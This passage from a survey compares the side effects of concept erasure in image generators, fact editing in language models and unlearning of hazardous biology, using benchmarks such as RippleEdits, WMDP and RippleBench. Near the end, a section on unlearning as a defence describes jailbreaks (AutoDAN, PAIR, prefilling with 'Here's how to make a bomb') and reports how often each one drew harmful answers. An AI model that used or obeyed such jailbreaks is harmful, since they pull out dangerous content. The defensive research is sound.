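The methods varied widely in how much damage they did. In the table below, "combinations" is the change in the average score on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of composite prompts. "Clothed versions" covers prompts that the researchers rewrote to remove nudity, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". FID compares the distribution of generated images with that of real photographs, and lower is better. The original model's FID was 17.87.

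| Method | Nudity removed | Combinations | Clothed versions | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% | 18.49 |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | −5.7% | −41.4% | 18.66 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% | 18.24 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −36.6% | 18.82 |
| ADV | 100% | −36.6% | −64.5% | 18.48 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% | 73.11 |

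Komaei Koma and colleagues emphasise a trade-off between erasing thoroughly and preserving combinations. Several of the most thorough methods caused severe damage, but ACE and ResAlign-u removed almost all nudity with little or no damage to combinations. Both still did worse on the clothed versions, the closest neighbours of what they had removed, so a method can avoid general damage and still cause selective damage.

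FID, a standard measure of image quality, would not have detected most of this. ADV's FID barely changed although the model lost over a third of its score on combinations. Some later evaluations test for specific failures instead. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) includes a separate score for cases where erasing nudity leaves no recognisable person in the picture.

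### Edits that replace instead of erase

Tests of replacement edits measure the same conflict with two scores. Generality is the share of related prompts whose images change as they should, and specificity is the share of nearby prompts whose images stay the same. Orgad and colleagues built a dataset of 147 edits for TIME, each with five prompts of each kind. After an edit that makes dogs green by default, "a puppy" should produce a green puppy, and "a cat" should still produce an ordinary-coloured cat.

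In the 2023 evaluation on 104 of the edits, TIME reached a generality of 69%. Specificity was 68%, compared with 90% for the unedited model, so the edits wrongly changed roughly one in five nearby prompts. The developer can adjust the balance between generality and specificity with a parameter that penalises changes to the weights. In an edit meant to place cows on a beach, a weak penalty put goats there too. A strong penalty prevented this but also stopped the edit from applying to paintings of cows.

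ReFACT seemed to improve both generality and specificity. Arad and colleagues tested it on TIME's dataset and on RoAD, a new set of 100 edits mainly about people in particular roles, such as the Prince of Wales. On RoAD, ReFACT scored 87% for generality and 95% for specificity, compared with 43% and 75% for TIME. It did worse on small changes to faces, where editing one feature could turn the subject into a different person.

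Gu and colleagues then showed in 2024 how much these results depended on the pass mark. The earlier tests counted an edit as successful if CLIP found the image closer to the new description than to the old one. Under this rule, a distorted face that resembles neither president can still pass. Gu and colleagues instead generated 50 images of the intended result with the unedited model and calculated the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of their CLIP scores. An edited image passed only if

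$$\mathrm{CLIP}(\text{image},\ \text{new description}) \ge \hat\mu - 2\hat\sigma$$

Under this criterion, ReFACT's success rate on the edited prompts themselves fell from 93% to 39% on RoAD. On TIME's dataset, the criterion even reversed the order of the two methods for generality:

| Evaluation on TIME's dataset | TIME: generality | TIME: specificity | ReFACT: generality | ReFACT: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
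| Orgad and colleagues | 69.0% | 68.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Arad and colleagues | 64.1% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| Gu and colleagues | 79.1% | 82.0% | 70.9% | 86.3% |

The choice of neighbours affected specificity scores even more. Gu and colleagues built a second dataset, CAKE, with 100 entries and 15 test prompts for each. Using the same criterion, they measured ReFACT's specificity as 89% on RoAD but only 31% on CAKE. EMCID, a related method that spreads its edits over several layers, scored 84% on RoAD and 20% on CAKE. RoAD's nearby prompts include other people, such as Prince Harry after an edit to the Prince of Wales, while CAKE's include "flag of the United States" after an edit to "the president of the United States".

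A possible explanation is that ReFACT takes its key from the activation at the last token of the subject, which is "States" in both prompts. If the two activations are similar, the edited layer will retrieve much the same value for the flag as for the president. TIME, which edits cross-attention instead, kept a specificity of 86% on CAKE, but it made the intended change in only 3.5% of cases, so the high score mostly reflects how little the edit did. All these scores are for methods from 2023 and 2024 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with shared wording applies to any test of specificity.

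### How far the results depend on the test

The damage from erasure can also look larger or smaller depending on how it is measured. Bui and colleagues counted an image as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five guesses. This measure tolerates confusion between similar breeds, so a poorly drawn spaniel may still pass. Their stricter measures showed a less clear-cut pattern, with weak effects on unrelated concepts as well. Such effects are easy to miss in a matrix that shows only the larger drops.

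Image quality can also decline while objects remain recognisable. *Erasing More Than Intended?* found that UCE hardly affected how often CLIP recognised objects that looked like the erased ones. But after UCE erased "cat", the score for freedom from distortion, given by a model trained on human ratings, fell from 88 to 72, about as far as with MACE and AdvUnlearn. Eleven people who compared 50 pairs of images also preferred the unedited model's pictures of neighbours for overall quality and found fewer distortions in them. Their preference was weaker when they judged how well the pictures matched their labels.

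The broad pattern holds across several versions of Stable Diffusion. Bui and colleagues found that damage was also concentrated among related concepts in version 2.1, and Saha and colleagues got nearly identical averages with versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. The gap between methods depends more on the version. In the experiment with ten classes, AGE preserved 96% of the remaining images on version 1.4 and ESD preserved 56%, while on version 2.1 the figures were 83% and 75%.

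These versions have much in common, so their agreement is weak evidence about newer designs. Even *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, from November 2026, reports its main nudity results on version 1.4 and shows an example from the newer Stable Diffusion 3. Wang and colleagues' FLUX experiments are therefore important because they showed selective harm to neighbours in a generator with a different text encoder.

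## What changing one fact does to related facts in a language model

Changing one fact often requires changing others, so an edit to a language model can fail by spreading too little or too far. Cohen and colleagues tested for both failures with their RippleEdits benchmark.

### Six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They report 5,000 edits, but the three subsets they describe total 4,000. The 2,000 "recent" edits add true facts from after July 2022, which the tested models had probably not seen in training. The 1,000 "random" and 1,000 "popular" edits replace a true fact with a false one, and the popular ones concern subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. The researchers used hand-written rules for 54 relations to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit.

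The questions fall under six criteria, shown here for the edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
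| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling of Prince |
| Relation specificity | Give the same answer as before about Prince's mother |

Both kinds of compositionality require two steps. In the first, the model goes from Prince to Carminowe and then to a fact about Carminowe. In the second, it must identify Prince as the founder of the record label before it can use the edited fact.

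The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more local change. They excluded failed edits and questions that relied on facts the model didn't already know, so the scores measure how well successful edits carry over to related facts. Average accuracy over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%.

Scores varied widely around these averages. For popular subjects in GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 100% on both subject aliasing and preservation, 45% and 21% on the two kinds of compositionality, 24% on relation specificity and 7% on logical generalization. Logical generalization was especially difficult for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 54% on it for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a well-known subject.

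An edit can disturb a related fact without updating it correctly. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in each of three models and found that the edited model gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of them. In the rest, the model either avoided answering, with words such as "unknown", or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer.

Some of the high scores also require little more than copying. For example, the correct answer to every subject-aliasing question is the name the edit just inserted. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) separated the RippleEdits questions whose answers appear in the text of the edit from those whose answers do not. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each new fact. Accuracy rose from 12% to 76% on the first group but fell from 9% to 8% on the second. MEMIT raised accuracy on the second group only to 13%.

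### Why the direct edit works and its consequences fail

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *ChainEdit* that MEMIT, applied to Llama-3-8B, changed the target fact in 99.8% of cases but scored only 18.6% on logical generalization. The edit success rate is high because ROME and MEMIT directly optimise the model's answer to the edited statement. Many tests also count an edit as successful if the new answer merely becomes more probable than the old one. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) instead required GPT-J to generate the new answer. ROME succeeded in 84% of cases and AlphaEdit, a later method that constrains each change to protect a sample of other knowledge, in 89%.

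The optimisation does not account for the edit's consequences. ROME stores Prince's new sibling under the key for "Prince". A question about Carminowe's siblings produces a different key, so the edited part of the matrix may contribute little to the answer.

Missing background knowledge does not explain the failures either. When Dong and colleagues kept only the questions for which Llama-3-8B knew the linking fact, an improved version of MEMIT still scored 19.5% on logical generalization.

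MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), shows the same gap for chains of two to four facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Since Watt worked at that university, the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator should now be headquartered in Beijing instead of Emeryville. Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these multi-step questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it recalled every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions correctly. Asking it to reason step by step raised that figure to 19.9%.

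He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, trace part of the problem to the order of a model's layers. To answer a two-step question without writing out its reasoning, a transformer has to retrieve the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose the question is which country the tallest building in the world is in. An edit that changes which building is tallest should work best in an early layer, while one that moves the building to another country should work best in a late layer. The researchers found this pattern in GPT-J:

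| Layer that ROME edited | Accuracy when the edited fact comes first | Accuracy when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

Late edits also depend more on the exact wording of the question. The cosine similarity between a subject's keys in two phrasings of the same question fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. An edited model may also give the edited fact instead of the final answer. For example, if an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the model may answer "Eiffel Tower" when asked which country the tallest building is in. After an edit at layer 5, this interference blocked about 30% of the answers the model would otherwise have got right, compared with 3% before editing.

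He and colleagues wrote the same fact into six layers. Average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%, and all of the gain came from questions in which the edited fact was the second step. But on a separate test of whether other subjects kept their original answers, the score fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

Editing is also incomplete in language models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports logical-generalization scores of 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream, but these come from only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream.

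### Why a sentence in the prompt does better

Cohen and colleagues compared weight edits with prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged and begins each prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. For popular subjects in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prompting scored 57% on logical generalization and 78% on relation specificity, compared with 22% and 21% for ROME. Prompting's average score across all three subsets was 29 points higher than ROME's in LLaMA and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX.

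One likely reason is that attention can bring information from the prompt into every layer, so the model can use the new fact as either the first or the second step of its reasoning. A weight edit, by contrast, takes effect only when a suitable key reaches the edited layer. The prompt also leaves the stored facts about Prince's mother intact. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) supports the first explanation with invented facts that could not have been in the model's training data. The model drew conclusions from these facts more reliably when they appeared in its prompt than when researchers fine-tuned it on them. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data included conclusions a model had already drawn from the facts in context.

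In Singh's test of 100 RippleEdits edits, supplying the fact in the prompt scored 40% on GPT-J and 44% on the newer Qwen2.5-7B, while ROME and AlphaEdit scored between 13% and 17%. On Qwen, ROME scored slightly lower than the unedited model. Prompting does not always score higher, though. *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a RippleEdits score of 26% for the "Imagine that" prompt on GPT-J, compared with 50% for MEMIT.

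Zhao and colleagues improved the prompt by adding worked examples that break a question into steps. Accuracy on MQuAKE's false edits reached 87% with Vicuna-7B, compared with 34% for an earlier method that stores edits outside the model. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they also showed the model the form of question it would have to answer. On RippleEdits, GPT-J reached 47.5% with the same approach, still slightly below MEMIT.

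A model may also abandon a fact that appears only in its prompt. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then gave it tasks where the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting carried the false fact into these tasks, while AlphaEdit mostly did not. But the prompted model often abandoned the fact when the researchers told it to reason from first principles or had another model argue against it.

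Fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, worked better. The new belief influenced related tasks and usually survived challenges, except when it plainly contradicted basic knowledge. Without the web pages and a special tag on the synthetic documents, the model mentioned the fact too often in answers to unrelated questions. Facts in a prompt can cause similar interference. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) points out that a deployed system has no advance indication of whether a question calls for new or old information.

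### Editing the consequences as well

A developer can work out the consequences of an edit and make those edits too, rather than relying on the model to infer them. ChainEdit does this with logical rules. It looks for frequent patterns in Wikidata, such as a person's mother usually being their father's spouse, and prompts the language model to judge whether each rule generally holds. If a developer then changes Alice's father to Carol, ChainEdit prompts the model for the name of Carol's spouse. If the answer is Mary, ChainEdit also changes Alice's mother to Mary in the model.

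With ChainEdit, MEMIT's logical-generalization score rose from 18.6% to 58.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 22.1% to 55.8% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Gains on Llama were much smaller for compositionality, whose combined score rose from 34.3% to 37.4%, and for relation specificity, which rose from 38.0% to 41.9%. Dong and colleagues also mined rules for the relations in RippleEdits, so the benchmark does not measure how well the method handles consequences that no rule covers. Some rules also leave it unclear which fact should change, such as whose parents to change when an edit makes two people siblings.

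PropMEND learns from examples instead of using explicit rules. Liu and colleagues trained a second network on 3,686 edits from RippleEdits. This network transforms the gradient from a new fact so that the edited model can also answer follow-up questions. On questions whose answers did not appear in the edit, Llama-3.2-1B scored 22.4%, the same as when it was given the fact in its prompt instead. In another test, with well-known entities, accuracy was 64.0% when the entities and relations resembled those in training but 17.7% when both were new. The second network apparently learned to handle particular kinds of consequence more than consequences in general.

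Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, try to improve propagation and preservation together. Their method, JNO, first lists the facts that should change with an edit and some that should not. It then chooses new values for all the changing facts at once by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

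For each changing fact $i$, $k_i$ is its key, $Wk_i$ is the value that the layer currently retrieves, $v_i$ is the new value and $o_i^*$ is the new answer. The first term favours values that produce the right answers. The second keeps each value close to the current one, and does so more strictly when $d_i$ is large, which happens when the fact's key resembles the key of a fact to be preserved. When two keys are close together, $s_{ij}$ is large and the third term brings their values closer together, because one matrix cannot easily produce very different outputs from similar inputs. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms.

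Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values still produce the intended answers. If too many do not, it rejects the edit, as it did for 3.7% of requests on Llama 3. The table's accuracy figures are for Llama-3-8B and include rejected edits.

| Criterion | MEMIT | Best earlier method | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 58.3% | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Compositionality | 38.9% | 49.3% | 58.2% |
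| Subject aliasing | 61.1% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 43.5% | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 37.6% | 49.7% | 63.8% |

JNO also led on all five criteria with GPT-J and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but its success rate on the edited facts themselves was about 3% lower than the best competitor's. Removing the second term from the formula mainly lowered scores for preservation and relation specificity, and removing the third mainly lowered scores on the tests of required change.

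MEMIT's logical-generalization score is three times as high here as it was without rules in the ChainEdit study, probably because Huang and colleagues gave every method the list of related facts to edit. Much of the progress on this criterion therefore comes from giving the method the facts that follow from an edit. Even with the list, JNO got about four in ten compositional questions wrong and failed more than a third of the preservation tests.

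Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores the consequences of an edit outside the model. *EchoEdit*, by Shi, Huang and colleagues, builds a graph of facts that an edit may affect, uses the language model to update or remove entries, and answers multi-step questions by splitting them into smaller ones. Such systems must also recognise when no stored edit applies. Singh tried every available choice on 1,689 questions from three common test sets and found no question for which ignoring the stored edits was the only right choice. Those test sets therefore cannot show whether a system ignores its stored edits when a question is unrelated to them.

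### Damage within one entity and across unrelated ones

An edit can change facts that should stay the same in two ways. A same-entity ripple affects other facts about the subject of the edit. For example, an edit that gives Prince a new sibling can also change the model's answer about his mother. A hidden-space ripple affects facts that have no obvious connection to the subject but are close to the edited fact in the model's internal representations.

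RippleEdits measures damage only within the same entity. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 XL on a wider range of about 30,000 Wikidata facts. They built two networks of these facts, one based on links in Wikidata and the other on the similarity of their embeddings. They then measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives a text lower probability.

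After 200 closely related MEMIT edits, average perplexity fell by 0.66 for facts one link away in Wikidata but rose by 2.61 for facts with no link to the edits. In the network based on internal similarity, it rose by 1.18 for the closest facts and fell by 0.80 for unconnected ones. In this test, internal similarity predicted the damage better than factual links did. Later measures such as GradSim and CLaRE build on this idea. The pattern did not hold for ROME. After 200 ROME edits, perplexity rose by 197 to 231 at every distance in both networks, which suggests general decline instead of selective damage.

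The researchers report that even the best existing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. They also argue that same-entity ripples are a special case of hidden-space ripples, because in both cases the edit alters parameters that other facts depend on. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from one small model, and a change in perplexity does not necessarily change an answer. Retraining the model on the five facts most similar to each edit reduced the damage, while retraining on ten worked slightly less well.

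### Too little and too much in the same model

Erasing a concept from an image model entails few other changes, whereas editing a fact in a language model often leaves related facts unchanged that should change and alters others that should not. Huang and colleagues measured both errors for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edited model gave the new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed. It lost the correct answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

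AlphaEdit made 67% of the required changes, the second-highest share, but also corrupted 71% of the facts it should have preserved, the highest share. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to find related facts, made the most required changes (68%) and corrupted the smallest share of the facts it should have preserved, though that was still 54%. Making more of the required changes therefore doesn't necessarily corrupt more of the other facts.

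## What removing hazardous biology does to a language model's other knowledge

Unlearning can target a single fact or a whole field of knowledge. Much of the evidence on the side effects of removing a field comes from hazardous biology. Developers want the model to lose knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon but keep the rest of biology, even though the two share most of their vocabulary and many of their facts.

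### WMDP and the damage that averages hide

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published with their RMU method. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Questions about actual weapons would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the benchmark asked about knowledge that leads up to weapons knowledge, resembles it or forms part of it. For example, the biology questions cover reverse genetics, which includes methods for reconstructing viruses. The experts also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, which supports using WMDP as a proxy.

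Researchers usually report a WMDP score alongside a general one, most often from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Ideally, WMDP accuracy falls to the 25% expected from guessing while MMLU accuracy stays the same. In the first release of their paper, in March 2024, Li and colleagues came close to this with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the model Zephyr-7B. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The scores for individual subjects were less reassuring:

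| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |
| All subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Both models' accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell to the level of random guessing. These questions are introductory, so Li and colleagues count the loss as collateral damage. The overall MMLU score barely changes because a 30-point loss in one of 57 subjects lowers an equally weighted average by only about half a point.

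The retain set probably contributed to the damage. Li and colleagues had collected papers on harmless biology to use as retain text, but CUT worked better with general Wikipedia text, because text too close to the target could reteach the model the hazardous knowledge. The training therefore gave the model no examples of how to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

Removing other subjects had mixed effects. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law, the model's accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing physics barely changed its accuracy on mathematics (34.6% to 33.5%), but that accuracy was low to begin with.

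### Damage that multiple-choice questions miss

A multiple-choice exam can also understate the damage, because choosing one of four answers is easier than writing one. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They took keywords from 200 texts on hazardous biology and had a language model write harmless open-ended questions around them. They then discarded any question that the forget set could help to answer, which left 105.

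Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the average grade fell from 7.8 before unlearning to 4.5 after it. The edited model received the lowest grade on 45.7% of the questions, usually because its reply was gibberish or incomplete. The original model never received that grade. MMLU accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

Ko and colleagues also trained a model to search for harmless questions that the edited model answered badly, such as how virology relates to fields like medicine and biochemistry. The edited model got the lowest grade on 98.7% of the 75 questions they kept from this search. Because the search selected for failures, this figure doesn't measure how common such questions are.

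A failed answer doesn't always mean that the model has lost the fact. In an example from *RA$^2$* (2026), a model edited with RMU correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green. When a note about a biosecurity risk review preceded the same question, the model answered "This is a saaaa". A preface about pathogens and toxins may resemble the forget set closely enough for RMU to disrupt the activations, though this is only one example. An exam without the preface would record the fact as preserved.

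### Measuring the damage at every distance

Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to measure what happens between the hazardous questions and the general exam. They produced its questions in four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, named the main topic of each of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A question about how anthrax toxin is produced, for example, became "Bacillus anthracis". This gave 584 different topics.
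2. A search program compared text embeddings of all English Wikipedia articles and returned the 1,000 closest to each topic.
3. Claude extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions based on them.
4. The researchers put the questions to each model before and after unlearning and averaged the change in accuracy at each distance, which gives the ripple curve.

The benchmark has 352,961 different questions. For "Influenza B virus", the ten closest articles include "Influenza A virus". "Rhinovirus" ranks between 50 and 100, "Herd immunity" between 250 and 500, and the database program "Berkeley DB" beyond 500. The main results measure distance by the cosine similarity of the embeddings instead of by rank.

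The curves would be misleading if questions close to the target were harder. To check, Rinberg and colleagues gave crowd workers a sample of the easier questions and a parallel set on school subjects. The workers answered 71% to 76% correctly when they could see the facts and 46% to 48% when they could not. Neither figure changed much with distance from the target.

The researchers then tested Llama3-8B-Instruct after applying each of eight unlearning methods. The original model was accurate at all distances. After unlearning, accuracy fell most near the target. With most methods it recovered further away, and with ELM it recovered smoothly.

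GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses in accuracy at every distance from the target. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and TAR trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge. RR, which redirects the activations for harmful text, and PB&J, which removes activation directions tied to the target, left accuracy on distant topics close to its original level. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that all eight methods cause non-trivial losses far from the target, but the losses from RR and PB&J must be fairly small.

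The curve also depends on when training stops, so two evaluators could draw different curves for the same method. Across eight saved stages of training, RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's dropped early and then partly recovered.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) found a similar decline with distance using ordinary Wikipedia text. They built 100 forget sets from ten subject areas and tested three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all six combinations of method and model, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other text from the same area and least on other areas. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable, had the strongest effect. On Llama, it multiplied perplexity by 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other text from the same area and 2.4 on other areas.

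The pattern was weaker when Su and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions. They tested only one combination this way, gradient ascent on Llama. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on related text and 2.9 on other areas. Because the last two figures are close, much of the damage outside the forget set was not specific to related text.

Other researchers have also found that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close to what is being removed. According to *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), retained texts were damaged more when their internal representations were closer to the forget set. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two more benchmarks, ConceptGuard and BLUR, support *PreUnlearn*'s conclusion that standard methods struggle to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related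 expertise.

Two facts may be close in this sense because they have the same form. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France also weakened the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Training can make "Paris" a less likely answer by disturbing what the model knows about capitals in general, and unlearning hazardous biology may disturb harmless biological concepts in the same way.

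### Why questions next to the target survive

RippleBench also revealed what looks like the opposite failure. Edited models did badly on the WMDP questions but much better on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think current methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts, so a low WMDP score can falsely suggest that the knowledge is gone.

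This resembles leakage in image generators. For example, Stable Diffusion still drew kittens after AdvUnlearn erased "cat". In both cases, the edit works well on the inputs that evaluators usually test but less well on similar ones.

If an image model can still draw a kitten after "cat" has been erased, the erasure clearly failed, because a kitten is a cat. A question about a neighbouring Wikipedia article, however, covers a different fact, often one that the developer wants a language model to keep. If a model can't answer an expert's question about making a virus more transmissible but can still name the animals that carry it, the unlearning may have worked as intended. Correct answers to neighbouring questions are evidence of leakage only if those answers are hazardous, and RippleBench doesn't label questions by hazard.

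There are other reasons to doubt that wording explains the whole gap. Li and colleagues designed RMU to learn from scientific papers, without access to the WMDP questions, so it can't have suppressed the questions' exact wording. The gap is also much smaller when the researchers plot accuracy against cosine similarity instead of rank, because rank exaggerates small differences between articles whose embeddings are close to the target's.

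The answer key may also add to the gap. In RippleBench, the correct answer is B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons, because the original and edited models answer the same questions. Their argument holds only if unlearning doesn't change the model's bias toward particular letters. A damaged model that always chose C would score 44%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, and would seem to have kept knowledge it had lost.

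A better test of leakage would ask for the same hazardous information in different words, or in another language.

### Does the curve depend on the method or the model?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They found nearly identical curves across models and concluded that the curve depends on the unlearning method, not the base model. If so, a developer could test a method on one model to learn how its effects spread to other knowledge, then apply the result to other models.

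The evidence for this claim is limited to three separate base models for ELM and two for RMU. ELM was tested on all four models, RMU only on Llama3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and the other six methods on only one model each. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so those two models are not fully independent.

The target was also the same each time, so the curves could be similar partly because of how biological topics relate to one another, regardless of the unlearning method. Su and colleagues found that the damage changed with the target even when the method and its settings stayed the same. Removing some subject areas caused wider losses, and some areas were more easily damaged, much like the fragile concepts in image generators.

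The results also suggest that the size of the damage depends on the model. Gradient ascent multiplied forget-set perplexity by 5.2 on Llama and 12.85 on Qwen. The order of the losses, from the forget set outward, was the same on both. It seems reasonable to expect the general shape of a curve to carry over to another model, but its height needs to be measured again.

All the models in these experiments have between 7 and 34 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The RippleBench models also learned mainly from English text. The experiments don't show whether larger models would separate hazardous from harmless biology more cleanly or connect the two more closely.

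Multiple-choice questions are also a limited measure of hazard. Li and colleagues note that a model may pick the right answer because it has memorised a sentence from a paper, without understanding the concept. The questions do not test whether a model would give useful help to someone planning an attack.

### When spread helps

Developers sometimes want unlearning to spread, because they can't list every dangerous question in advance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, trained models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 different ones. They used several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. AutoDAN and PAIR revise a prompt automatically until it works, while prefilling forces the model to begin its reply with words such as "Here's how to make a bomb". The table gives the share of unseen requests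 that Mistral-7B answered harmfully.

| Defence | Hand-written jailbreaks | AutoDAN | PAIR | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 94% | 73% | 92% |
| Training to refuse | 27.3% | 77% | 65% | 85% |
| RMU | 14.6% | 18% | 52% | 3% |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.4% | 8% | 19% | 0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 1.7% | 4% | 26% | 0% |

Circuit Breaker is another name for RR. Safe Unlearning makes harmful answers less probable and trains the model to refuse. All three unlearning methods protected against unseen requests better than refusal training alone, and general-ability scores changed little.

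Zhang and colleagues attribute this to similarities among harmful answers, which can share steps and opening phrases even when the requests differ. In the original model, harmful answers also produce activations that cluster separately from those for harmless answers, so an edit that disrupts part of the cluster may disrupt the rest. Requests that drew on more scattered knowledge, such as one for a post attacking disabled people, were harder to defend against.

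It is less clear that the models forgot how to carry out the other crimes. RMU raised the perplexity of harmful answers to the unseen requests from about 2 to more than 4,500, so the model became very unlikely to write them. But RMU can also turn a harmless question into gibberish when the context resembles the forget set, as the chlorophyll example shows. The model may still have the knowledge but be unable to express it in that context.

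This could also help explain why editing suppressed answers to harmful requests outside the training set but left the model able to answer many RippleBench questions close to the target. If the model represents harmful answers as a group, an edit to some of them may affect others in the group but largely spare answers to encyclopaedic questions about the same subjects.

The side effects sometimes included refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Safe Unlearning raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on such requests from 4.0% to 29.6%. With Circuit Breaker, the rate was only 5.2%, so strong protection didn't always require many more of these refusals.

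### When unlearning stays in one language

A user can also reach the same knowledge in another language. Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Amnesia*, using the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B and facts about invented authors in ten languages. They made the model unlearn the facts in one language at a time and measured how much of each correct answer's original probability remained in the other languages.

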